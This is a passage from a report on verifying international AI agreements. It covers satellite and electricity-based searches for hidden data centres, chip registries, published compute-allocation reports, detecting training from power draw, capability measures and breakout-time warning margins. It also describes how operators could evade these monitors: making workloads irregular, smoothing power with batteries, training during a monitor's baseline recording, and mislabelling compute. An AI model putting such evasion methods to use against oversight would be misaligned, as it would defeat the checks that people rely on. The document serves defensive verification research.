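Fewer than one in fifty of the flagged buildings is an undeclared AI facility, even though the test is very good by most standards. A monitor that accused the owners of all 102 buildings would soon lose its credibility.

Now suppose the monitor applies a second test with the same error rates to the flagged buildings, and that the two tests make their mistakes independently:

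1.8 × 0.9 = about 1.6 real sites

100 × 0.01 = about one false lead

More than half of the remaining leads are real, which is enough to justify asking for an inspection. But real sites drop off the list too, and there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of the two is missing from it.

A monitor more worried about missing a site could investigate every building that either test flags. That would catch 99% of real sites but also produce about 200 false leads.

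These improvements depend on the two tests' errors being independent. If the second test also wrongly flags half of the buildings that the first wrongly flagged, about 50 false leads remain alongside the 1.6 real sites, and only one lead in 32 is real. If it wrongly flags all of them, it removes no false leads. Likewise, when the same cause hides a facility from both tests, flagging every building that either test picks out catches no more than using one test alone.

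Koopmanschap and Barten treat photographs and electricity records as independent. That is a fair assumption for a disguised facility, because a building that looks ordinary may still use a lot of power. It is less convincing for false alarms. In their own analysis, supermarkets and hospitals have cooling equipment like a small data centre's and also draw power around the clock, so both methods are likely to flag the same buildings.

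News reports and satellite images can also miss the same sites. Epoch AI explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some sites are so obscure that no news story, rumour or database mentions them. An analyst who relies on such sources to decide where to look will never order a close-up image of those sites, even if their cooling towers would be easy to recognise.

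### Six layers of verification

A monitor therefore needs sources that fail for different reasons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six such sources, or "layers". The study draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and concerns activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers. One is security features built into the chips, which could record what the chips do. Two more use separate devices, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure quantities such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues count satellite images and public information only as supplements, because they consider these sources less robust.

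They argue that any one layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself. Several together would be stronger, since a flaw in a chip's security has little bearing on whether an engineer reports a violation. Among the 10,000 buildings, a refrigerated warehouse might look like a data center in both camera images and power readings, but its staff are unlikely to report a secret AI cluster.

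Some layers are more useful than others at an undeclared site. Nobody can attach a device to a cluster that hasn't been found, so finding it would presumably depend mostly on the three layers that rely on people. These layers are also the closest to being ready. Whistleblower programmes and interviews have precedents and need no new technology, whereas much of the equipment for the other layers does not exist yet or has never been tested against a determined adversary. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 ways to check restrictions on AI research, also treats covert projects separately from declared organisations and chips.

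However, the layers that depend on people can fail together. Baker and colleagues note that a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and that interviews depend on how well those people lie. A small, loyal team could defeat both. Running 100,000 chips takes more people than running 1,000, which is another reason small sites are harder to detect.

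### How much compute a state could hide

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which includes a model of covert AI projects. It presents its recommended plan as a fictional history in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can audit.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the plan, summarises estimates that the two governments could account for 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast about the plan gives a similar figure, with about 99% of AI compute in large data centres that owners could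 declare.

The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently, and that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and does it well. The 1.5% that Alexander leaves unaccounted for is therefore near the pessimistic end. The world total was about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, so the range corresponds to 15,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten, who started from the physical signs of a data centre, reached a broadly similar range for what a determined owner might hide.

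The 98.5% figure is the share of chips that the two governments could locate, not the chance of catching a covert project. The chance of discovering what happens to the remaining chips is a separate and much vaguer estimate. The plan concludes that the other side would very likely detect a project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, though with less confidence than its other conclusions. A critic in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan puts the chance that espionage would expose a covert project at over 70%. Nobody has been able to test either judgement.

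Under the plan's assumptions, some hidden chips are tolerable because they would achieve little. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has those 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million. Half of the world's total is used for AI research and development, so the open projects have 200 times as much compute for research as the covert one. According to Astral Codex Ten, the authors estimate that a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

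Critics doubt that compute will matter so much. One commenter expects researchers to discover, and probably publish, a learning method so efficient that it could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. A ratio of 200 to 1 would then offer little protection. Plan A adds to this risk by requiring companies to publish their research, which would give covert projects new methods too. Plan A's authors reply that it contains other measures to slow progress in algorithms. Another commenter estimates that about 90% of such progress depends on large amounts of compute.

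A participant discusses a stricter alternative, in which the two governments would share new methods but keep them from the public. The participant says that once a very efficient method exists, both governments could run it in secret, and neither could tell whether the other was.

The critic who trusts espionage and the AI Futures Project also disagree about what a covert project could do with a better model. The critic thinks a hidden group could use one to plan the seizure of part of the large, lawful stock of compute that Plan A permits, and so prefers to dismantle the chip industry. The AI Futures Project replies that 100,000 hidden chips would matter little in a world full of AI compute, but might matter a great deal if there were almost no other compute.

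The estimate of more than a decade depends on the assumption that compute determines the pace of AI progress. That assumption fits the recent past reasonably well, but a monitoring body that counted only chips could not tell when it stopped being true.

### Data centres under the sea

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide a training run on the seabed, using 100,000 H100-equivalents. The underwater data centres built to date are much smaller. Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers in a sealed capsule off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, drawing 240 kilowatts. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander operates two modules off Hainan with about 400 servers each.

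The cluster in the study would need 150 to 200 MW, spread over 75 to 100 capsules. Submarine cables could supply that much power, since existing ones carry several times more, and the sea would provide the cooling. Repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Many interruptions need no repair, but technicians regularly have to reseat connectors and clean optical parts by hand, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, at great cost and with long delays. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a rich state that valued secrecy over efficiency would find an undersea cluster worthwhile.

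Such a cluster would be hard to detect once it was running. In most open coastal water, currents would disperse the heat until any surface warming was smaller than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. In calm inland water, the surface might warm by about 0.7°C, or as much as 2.4°C in summer, which a satellite could detect. HotSat-2, the high-resolution thermal satellite that might reveal warm roofs on land, lacks the pair of infrared bands that scientists use to measure sea temperature accurately.

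Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away. A country's territorial sea extends about 22 kilometres from its coast, so the microphones would probably have to be inside it. Ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency, so an analyst would still need a sonar image to know what was there.

Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need pressure-resistant hulls similar to those such a cluster would need. Perhaps 20 to 30 of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships can lay the power cables it would require. Those ships carry tracking transponders, and radar satellites can help identify a ship whose transponder is off. Frequent maintenance visits would give observers more chances to notice the cluster. But a state might lay the cable before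 monitoring began, or observers might mistake the work for an ordinary commercial project.

Teague and colleagues consider an underwater cluster a much less likely way to evade an agreement than an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Their estimates are rough calculations that nobody has checked against a real underwater cluster of this size, but the difficulty of maintenance is enough to make the ranking plausible. A monitoring body can track a few dozen cable ships cheaply, but searching the seabed is probably a poor use of money while it is easier to hide a site on land.

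### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

If a registry recorded every chip from the factory onwards, a monitor would have to search only for the chips that already existed when the registry opened. Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to keep working however low the threshold falls, because recording each chip is no harder when 100 chips are enough for a breach than when it takes 100,000. A lower threshold does make it easier to steal enough chips in transit. Searching for buildings has a physical limit near 10 MW, or somewhat lower if the cases missing from Clymer's sample would show a better result.

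The main advantage of searching is that a state can do it alone. A registry needs the cooperation of manufacturers and governments, including China's, because it would otherwise omit Huawei's chips. If a rival refuses to take part, a satellite search is the only option left. It can also expose errors in the registry, for example by showing a large data centre running where the registry lists no chips.

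The value of a registry depends heavily on when it opens, because chips that already exist by then have to be traced by other means. There were about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and there would be about 200 million at the start of 2029 if the world's stock grows as Plan A's scenario assumes. A state that had hidden 1.5% of the 2026 stock, or 225,000 H100-equivalents, and could add no more would hold only 0.1% of the 2029 stock. Its chips would also wear out. One participant in the Plan A discussion said his understanding was that most chips fail after about five years of use.

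A hidden stock of compute can become more dangerous even as its share of the world's compute shrinks, because better algorithms could let the same 225,000 H100-equivalents train a stronger model every year. The falling share is reassuring if the main danger is one actor jumping decisively ahead of the others, but much less so if the danger is anyone reaching a certain capability.

Koopmanschap and Barten caution that although detection is the weakest part, research should not necessarily concentrate on it, because progress may be easier on the other two problems. An early-warning body with limited funds therefore has good reason to open chip records as soon as possible and to use satellites mainly to check those records and to watch countries that stay outside the agreement.

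## Signs from compute use and model capability

Suppose a company has 200,000 H100s in a finished data centre, all used to answer customers' questions. The company then moves half of them to developing its next model. No new building appears, no chips arrive, and the cooling towers look the same in satellite photographs. Those 100,000 chips could finish the 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier example in about 29 days.

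Customers might notice slower answers or tighter limits on use, but a surge in demand would have the same effect. The company's own records would be much clearer evidence. Its scheduling software, which assigns jobs to chips, can log what ran where and for how long. Its customer records would probably show fewer tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) served each day. An electricity meter might also show a shift between inference and training, because they draw power in different patterns. The logs are easier to interpret than meter readings, but the company controls the logs.

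### Publishing how a company divides its compute

In November 2026 Dean and Larsen described how a company could turn such logs into a public report, which they want to use to verify a deliberate slowdown. The think tank IFP and the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also propose slowing AI development by changing how companies allocate compute. An early-warning body could use such public reports without asking anyone to slow down.

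Under the scheme, the company enters every job in a database and measures it in GPU-hours (one GPU, such as an H100, running for one hour). Each entry gives the type of chip and the time window. Entries for research jobs also list the owner, code and datasets, and link to any further jobs or AI agents the job started. Entries for customer requests also list the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trains on the exchange. These records contain trade secrets and private conversations, so companies are unlikely to hand them over in full.

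The company then converts the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. One of Dean and Larsen's example entries is a training job that took 96,000 hours on GB200 chips. At Epoch AI's rate of about 2.5 H100s per chip, the job counts as 240,000 H100-hours. This weighting can change the result a great deal. If a company served customers on 100,000 H100s and did its research on 100,000 GB200s, a raw count would put research at half of its compute. The weighted share is:

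250,000 ÷ (100,000 + 250,000) = 71%

Sorting the jobs is harder. AI classifiers and human reviewers decide which ones count as capability work, meaning anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes training, experiments on algorithms, data preparation, and any internal inference that supports these activities. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, a 2025 paper on similar rules, warns that the choice of what to count can discourage responsible risk management. For instance, a company would have a reason to run fewer safety tests if those tests pushed it over a limit.

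In one of Dean and Larsen's invented examples, a company spends 64% of its compute on capability research and 19% on serving customers. Another 2% goes to serving customers whose exchanges the company later trains on. Safeguards against misuse and other research take 4% each, and 7% is idle.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing these shares every two weeks. For the company with 200,000 H100s, the share serving customers would fall from 100% to 50%, an obvious drop. But if the company moved the chips on the first day of a reporting period, its training run would be almost half finished by the end of the period. If it moved them midway through the period, the first report would show an average of 75%, and the full drop would appear only in the next one.

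A company could also put capability research under a harmless label. To discourage this, each report would describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category, which the company would pick at random in proportion to their compute. Suppose that 10% of the compute in the harmless categories really went to capability work, and that a reader would recognise such a project from its description. The chance that at least one of the 30 would be a mislabelled project is:

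1 − 0.9^30 = 96%

If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would fall to 45%. Sampling every two weeks would then probably expose the mislabelling within a month or two, as long as the descriptions were honest.

Dean and Larsen also want an outside auditor to check each report. They say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even during a slowdown. They reached that figure by reasoning about possible attacks, and no trial audit has confirmed it.

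If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, the company with 200,000 H100s could hide the use of 12,000 of them, which would take about eight months to complete the 10^26 FLOP run. A company with the whole capacity of the Abilene site could hide about 61,000 H100-equivalents and finish in 47 days. So the scheme would catch a company suddenly moving half its chips, but a very large developer could still hide a substantial project within the margin of error. Dean and Larsen are especially worried about compute outside the company's own records and about misclassified research. They note that either problem can arise without anyone lying.

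### Telling training from inference by electricity

A power meter provides evidence that doesn't come from the company's own software. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate and then exchange results about once a second, and their power draw dips during each exchange. Power draw during inference usually lacks this regular pattern because customers' requests arrive irregularly.

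*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a way to detect forbidden training from the electric current flowing into a GPU. Kimpson used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and senses changes in the current, to record 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work (idling and inference). The model flags whatever looks different, so it needs no examples of forbidden training.

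The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the recording windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, the GPU switched between declared inference and hidden training. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds good, but a large data centre has a great many chips. If each of 100,000 chips had its own monitor with the same error rate:

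100,000 ÷ 8.8 hours = about 11,000 false alarms per hour

The true rate is also very uncertain, because a single alarm is statistically consistent with anything from one every hour and a half to one every two weeks. A monitoring body could cut the rate sharply by responding only when many chips raised an alarm together and kept doing so. That would take longer than three seconds, but a delay of an hour is easily acceptable for early warning.

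The recording of permitted work is a more serious weakness. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the GPU idled, so an inspector would soon notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm when it happens later. An inspector would therefore need another way to know what the chips were doing during the recording.

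*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used a similar probe on a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip, to record 17 AI models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI, and made 680 recordings of attempts at evasion. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that a probe of this kind told training apart from inference and other work with 97% accuracy.

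Their own study, from October, examines whether a meter on a whole data centre's power supply could do the same. This is more practical, because inspectors are unlikely to get a sensor on every chip. But many jobs run behind a single meter, and the rhythm of a training run drifts whenever a slow chip or a congested network holds up the rest. A test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it.

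Kimpson and his co-authors borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It splits five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

score = average strength of the oscillation along the path − penalty for changes in frequency

A training rhythm that drifts still scores well because the path can follow the drift. Inference also fluctuates, but no single slowly changing frequency stays strong for long. The researchers set the alarm level so that only 1% of five-minute windows without a large hidden run would exceed it.

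At that level the method detected at least 96% of training runs that made no attempt to hide. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%.

The researchers also tried eight ways of disguising training. Only making the work extremely irregular often defeated the method, and the most effective version hid 73% of the five-minute windows. A test that combined a full day's windows still caught 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Combining windows also reduces false alarms at ordinary sites, where acting on each of the day's 288 windows separately would produce about three a day.

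In an experiment on one GPU, an operator who disguised the training needed 93% more compute to produce an equally good model. With the same increase, the 29-day run would take 56 days. But the experiment used a model with only 30 million parameters, and the increase could be quite different for a large one.

### From a laboratory result to a working monitor

The October detection rates come from simulated power readings. The researchers based the training part of the simulation on published measurements, but they had to design the inference part themselves and have not checked it against a real site. The November experiment measured real current, but at a GPU. Neither study shows that detection works with a meter outside a working data centre, and the October researchers say they don't yet have the equipment to test that.

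A real site would also have more sources of false alarms. Some inference has a regular rhythm, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, and a chip's power controls can make its power draw oscillate. If the operator is allowed to train small models, the meter will pick up the rhythm of that training too. Batteries between the meter and the chips could smooth the load until no rhythm remained, and an operator might install them simply to protect the electricity grid. An inspector could put a meter between the batteries and the chips, but that requires more access to the site.

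The size of a hidden job is even harder to establish. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only a weak limit on the total amount of hidden computation.

Even a perfect detector of training would miss some capability work, because some of it is inference. Dean and Larsen count AI agents that write a company's research code as capability work, along with the practice attempts that models generate during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). On a power meter, both might look much like serving customers. Power readings are therefore best used to check a company's logs. A strong training rhythm at a site that reports only inference would justify questioning the company, but the absence of one would not rule out a change.

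### Measuring what the models can do

Logs and meters show how a company uses its chips but not how capable the resulting models are. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by a model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. METR tests models individually and on no fixed schedule. It evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added the result to its chart in May, so the public record lacked the result for about two months after the test.

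METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the Mythos result was already "at least 16 hours". A monitoring body could tell that a model had reached 16 hours, but not whether its true horizon was 20 hours or 200. The calculation is also open to dispute. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

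A composite index can cover a wider range of capability than a single benchmark (a standard test of AI models). Benchmarks quickly become too easy, and researchers can compare two models directly only if both have scores on the same one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded, describes a way to put many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses this approach in its Capabilities Index and reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

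Individual scores are much less certain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, but Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval from 158.4 to 170.3. At the recent pace, the width of that interval is equivalent to:

11.9 points ÷ 14 points per year = 0.85 years, or about ten months

Differences between models may be more certain than this suggests, because some errors probably affect all scores alike. Still, a lead of a few months could easily be smaller than the uncertainty. The best models are also approaching the maximum scores on the tests behind the index, so Epoch AI will need harder tests to keep it useful. Epoch's *GPT-5 mini*, a page comparing that model with others, lists best scores of 96% on one test of abstract reasoning and 100% on a set of very hard mathematics problems.

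The index can detect a change in the pace of progress, but slowly. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. The analysis includes a model from November 2025, so it came at least 19 months after the earlier date. Even with that much data, several different curves fitted well, and Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate of growth. An unreleased model doesn't appear in a public index unless its developer lets someone test it.

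Companies can see their own unreleased models, and some now measure how much of their research is done by AI. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

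This measure could give the earliest sign of a decisive jump, because a company whose AI does its research might speed up without adding chips. It is also the easiest to dispute. OpenAI chose the definition, took the measurements and decided when to publish. A company may want to report a high figure to impress investors or a low one to reassure regulators. Without a shared definition, outsiders also cannot compare companies.

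### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI offered a more precise number. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers publish the perplexity of their base models. A base model is the product of pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts the next token in text it has not seen before. OpenAI reports the logarithm:

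log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

A lower score is better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. A recent model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to pass common limits until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models.

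Perplexity is attractive for early warning mainly because a developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, long before releasing a product. The figure could go into the same fortnightly report as the compute shares, and an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with continuing access inside the company) could check it. The proposal has not yet led to regular reporting. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date.

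Comparing companies is difficult because the score depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code. Microsoft has reported 0.819 for one of its base models, close to the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores can be compared only because Microsoft uses the same token system and OpenAI let it use the same test text. Comparing other developers would require a common test set and a different unit. Pachocki also points out that no text is perfectly predictable. Scores will level off as they approach an unknown minimum, and small improvements near it may bring large gains in capability.

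Perplexity's greatest weakness is that it covers only pretraining. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training, especially those that taught models to reason step by step. A trigger based on perplexity alone would therefore have missed the 2024 acceleration that Epoch identified, the largest recent change in the pace of progress. The scores have since started falling quickly again. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation.

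### How better algorithms erode a threshold

Perplexity does have one clear advantage over a compute threshold, which is that it still registers progress when a developer achieves more with the same chips. A fixed threshold gradually stops matching the capability its authors had in mind. If C is the compute that a capability needs today and algorithms become g times more efficient each year, then after t years it needs:

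C ÷ g^t

At a threefold yearly gain, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP now will need about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later. The table shows the effect on two sites, assuming their chips stay the same.

| Years from now | Compute needed (FLOP) | Time on 10,000 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 96 days | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 32 days | 322 days |
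| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 11 days | 107 days |

So within two years, the smaller site, which satellites may well miss, could achieve in less than a year what once took a very large cluster a month. None of the later runs would trigger a rule with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Barnett's range runs from a threefold gain to a sixtyfold one. A year from now, after a sixtyfold gain, the 10,000-chip site would need only about five days. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also estimates the rate, with results higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The estimates probably differ partly because researchers measure different things. A study of pretraining alone would leave out most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while one based on benchmark scores would include it.

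A monitoring body could lower its threshold each year to keep up, but it would have to guess the rate. If it assumed threefold yearly gains and the true figure was tenfold, the threshold would be about 11 times too high after two years. If it lowered the threshold faster, it would have to check many more ordinary training runs.

Sudden gains at a single company are harder to allow for. Pachocki thinks AI could produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027. A company might keep such advances to itself, and an industry-wide estimate of efficiency would not reveal them. A body that received both compute logs and perplexity scores from the company would have a better chance of detecting them. If one base model took 10^26 FLOP to train and a later one took 3.3 × 10^25, and both had the same perplexity on the same text, the company's pretraining would have become about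 three times as efficient.

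## The delays between a first sign and a response

Suppose a company's compute report shows that half its chips have moved from serving customers to training. Someone still has to read the report, check it, visit the site, decide what it means and do something about it, and the training run continues all the while. The warning margin is the time left at the end:

warning margin = breakout time − (time to notice + confirm + gain access + decide + act)

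Breakout time runs from the first observable step of a buildup to the decisive jump. If detecting the buildup and responding to it take longer than this, the response comes too late, however good the detection was. Wasil and colleagues similarly define "early" detection as detection before a state gains any meaningful unauthorised advantage. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, a treaty to limit nuclear arms. In that assessment, collecting information, judging whether any cheating matters, and having countermeasures ready in time are separate stages.

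### Where the time goes

Evidence of a buildup usually exists before anyone looks at it, so noticing takes time. Analysts order a close-up satellite image only after something has drawn their attention to a site, and companies publish their spending months after it occurs. Capability tests also lag. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited staff capacity may delay the measurement of a new model or prevent it altogether.

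Most first signs have an innocent explanation, so a monitor needs a second source to confirm a suspicion, and that takes time. Getting inside the site takes even longer if nobody has agreed on the terms of access. The owner has trade secrets to protect, and an owner with something to hide benefits from every week spent arguing over who may enter.

Governments then have to decide whether to act, and they may disagree about the evidence, or accept it and still prefer to do nothing. In Gan's model of a mutual pause in AI development, a country that catches the other cheating can restart its own programme. Restarting is worthwhile only if the position it recovers outweighs the extra cost and the extra risk of a catastrophe. When Gan assumes that a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leading country prefers not to restart until both sides have done about six months of safety research.

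The time needed to act depends on the response. A government can send a protest in a day, but cutting off chip exports does not affect the chips a rival already has, and building a competing cluster can take years. Research on monitoring offers little guidance on responses. *How to Catch a GPU*, for example, covers detection but does not specify what should follow.

### Two illustrations

These two cases use invented numbers. In the first, a company visibly builds a new site for 18 months and then does a three-month training run. In the second, a company redirects chips it already has, so the breakout time is just the three-month run. The monitoring chain takes the same time in both cases.

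| | Illustration 1: new site | Illustration 2: redirected chips |
|---|---|---|
| Visible construction | 18 months | None |
| Training run | 3 months | 3 months |
| **Breakout time** | **21 months** | **3 months** |
| Notice | 5 months | 5 months |
| Confirm | 2 months | 2 months |
| Gain access | 3 months | 3 months |
| Decide | 3 months | 3 months |
| Act | 4 months | 4 months |
| **Monitoring chain** | **17 months** | **17 months** |
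| **Warning margin** | **4 months** | **−14 months** |

Both cases place the decisive jump at the end of the run. That is pessimistic if the company needs several runs or a long period of testing before it benefits.

The four-month margin for the new site would disappear if the chain took 25% longer than planned, or if the builders were quick. xAI had its first 100,000 chips running at Colossus 1 about four months after the first visible work. At that pace, with a three-month run, the breakout time would be seven months and the same chain would be ten months late. The stages could overlap, however. A monitor that asked for access while still confirming the first sign would save two months.

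Construction time also varies by country. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that major projects move fastest in the United States and the United Arab Emirates and slowest in Germany. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to build faster, which shortens the warning time.

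For the redirected chips, speeding up any single stage would not make the response arrive in time. Even if the monitor noticed the change immediately, the response would be nine months late, and the time needed to act is by itself longer than the run.

### Significant quantities and conversion times

Nuclear inspectors have long used a calculation of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert material from civilian plants to make weapons. It starts from the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It then estimates the conversion time, how long a state would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a weapon.

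| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal, or metal of highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium oxide and other unirradiated compounds | The same | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium still inside used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium (under 20% uranium-235) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

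These estimates assume that a state already has all the plants it needs, has practised with substitute materials and has built the rest of the weapon. They leave out the time needed for transport and final assembly.

The conversion time determines how often inspectors must check. The IAEA's goal for each facility includes a timeliness component, which is the periodic checks needed to conclude that nobody has abruptly removed a significant quantity. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time, which means weeks for separated plutonium, one to three months for used fuel and up to a year for low enriched uranium. Inspectors may take longer in a state where the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

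This is not very demanding when judged by the warning margin. If inspectors notice missing plutonium oxide after three weeks, the state may already have made it into metal parts, leaving no time for access, decisions or action. The IAEA relies partly on deterrence, since a state that expects early detection may never try to divert material. The agency concedes that this effect is essentially impossible to quantify.

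The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was also meant to lengthen the breakout time, keeping Iran at least a year away from a bomb, according to *AI breakout time* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong. A year gives other governments a reasonable chance to complete all five stages. The deal later broke down, which the essay attributes to politics rather than the one-year design.

*AI breakout time* proposes a similar target for an AI pause. Governments would permit a model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would need at least two to three years to reach a gravely dangerous level. The target is longer than Iran's because AI progress is harder to predict. If governments overestimate the breakout time by a factor of three, a three-year target still leaves them one year, while a one-year target leaves four months. The essay describes a true breakout time of one year as long enough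 for slow institutions to react, but the 17-month chain in the illustrations would take five months longer.

The target may also be out of reach. The essay's author thinks AI is only one to two years from being able to improve itself without human help, and therefore suggests destroying the weights of the newest models. That would set developers back only as far as the best models whose weights are already public, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind. AI would then be at most 18 to 32 months from improving itself, and developers would probably move faster the second time. Tight limits on chips would have to provide the rest of the delay.

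### Why compute has no significant quantity

The nuclear calculation depends on a fixed amount of material, and AI has no equivalent. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous next year as it is today. Nobody has agreed how much compute produces a decisive jump, and any figure would soon go out of date as algorithms improved. In the four proposals mentioned earlier that cap total training compute, the caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

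Without an agreed quantity, a monitor cannot calculate a conversion time either. It can work out when a cluster will reach 10^26 FLOP, but not whether the resulting model will give its owner a decisive lead.

AI differs from nuclear material in other ways that shorten the breakout time. A strong AI model helps researchers build the next one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't speed up enrichment of the other half. *AI breakout time* argues that developers would therefore get from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous model faster than from 60% to 80%. A pause set at a higher level of capability gives less warning, even if the permitted models are harmless. The Iran deal also applied to a country that had no bomb, while AI companies already own millions of chips they could redirect.

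Some of the IAEA's methods apply to monitoring compute. The agency distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes a little at a time. A company that moves half its chips to training in one day resembles abrupt diversion, and frequent checks should catch it. Mislabelling a few per cent of compute every month is closer to protracted diversion, and an auditor would have to compare accounts over a longer period to detect it. A monitor should also share the agency's pessimism about preparations and assume that the developer has its code, data and staff ready and is waiting only for chips.

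### A window that shrinks

A breakout time that is long enough when an agreement starts may be too short later. In Gan's model of a pause, the leading country stays ahead of a cheating follower only if:

time to detect + time to restart < follower's catch-up time

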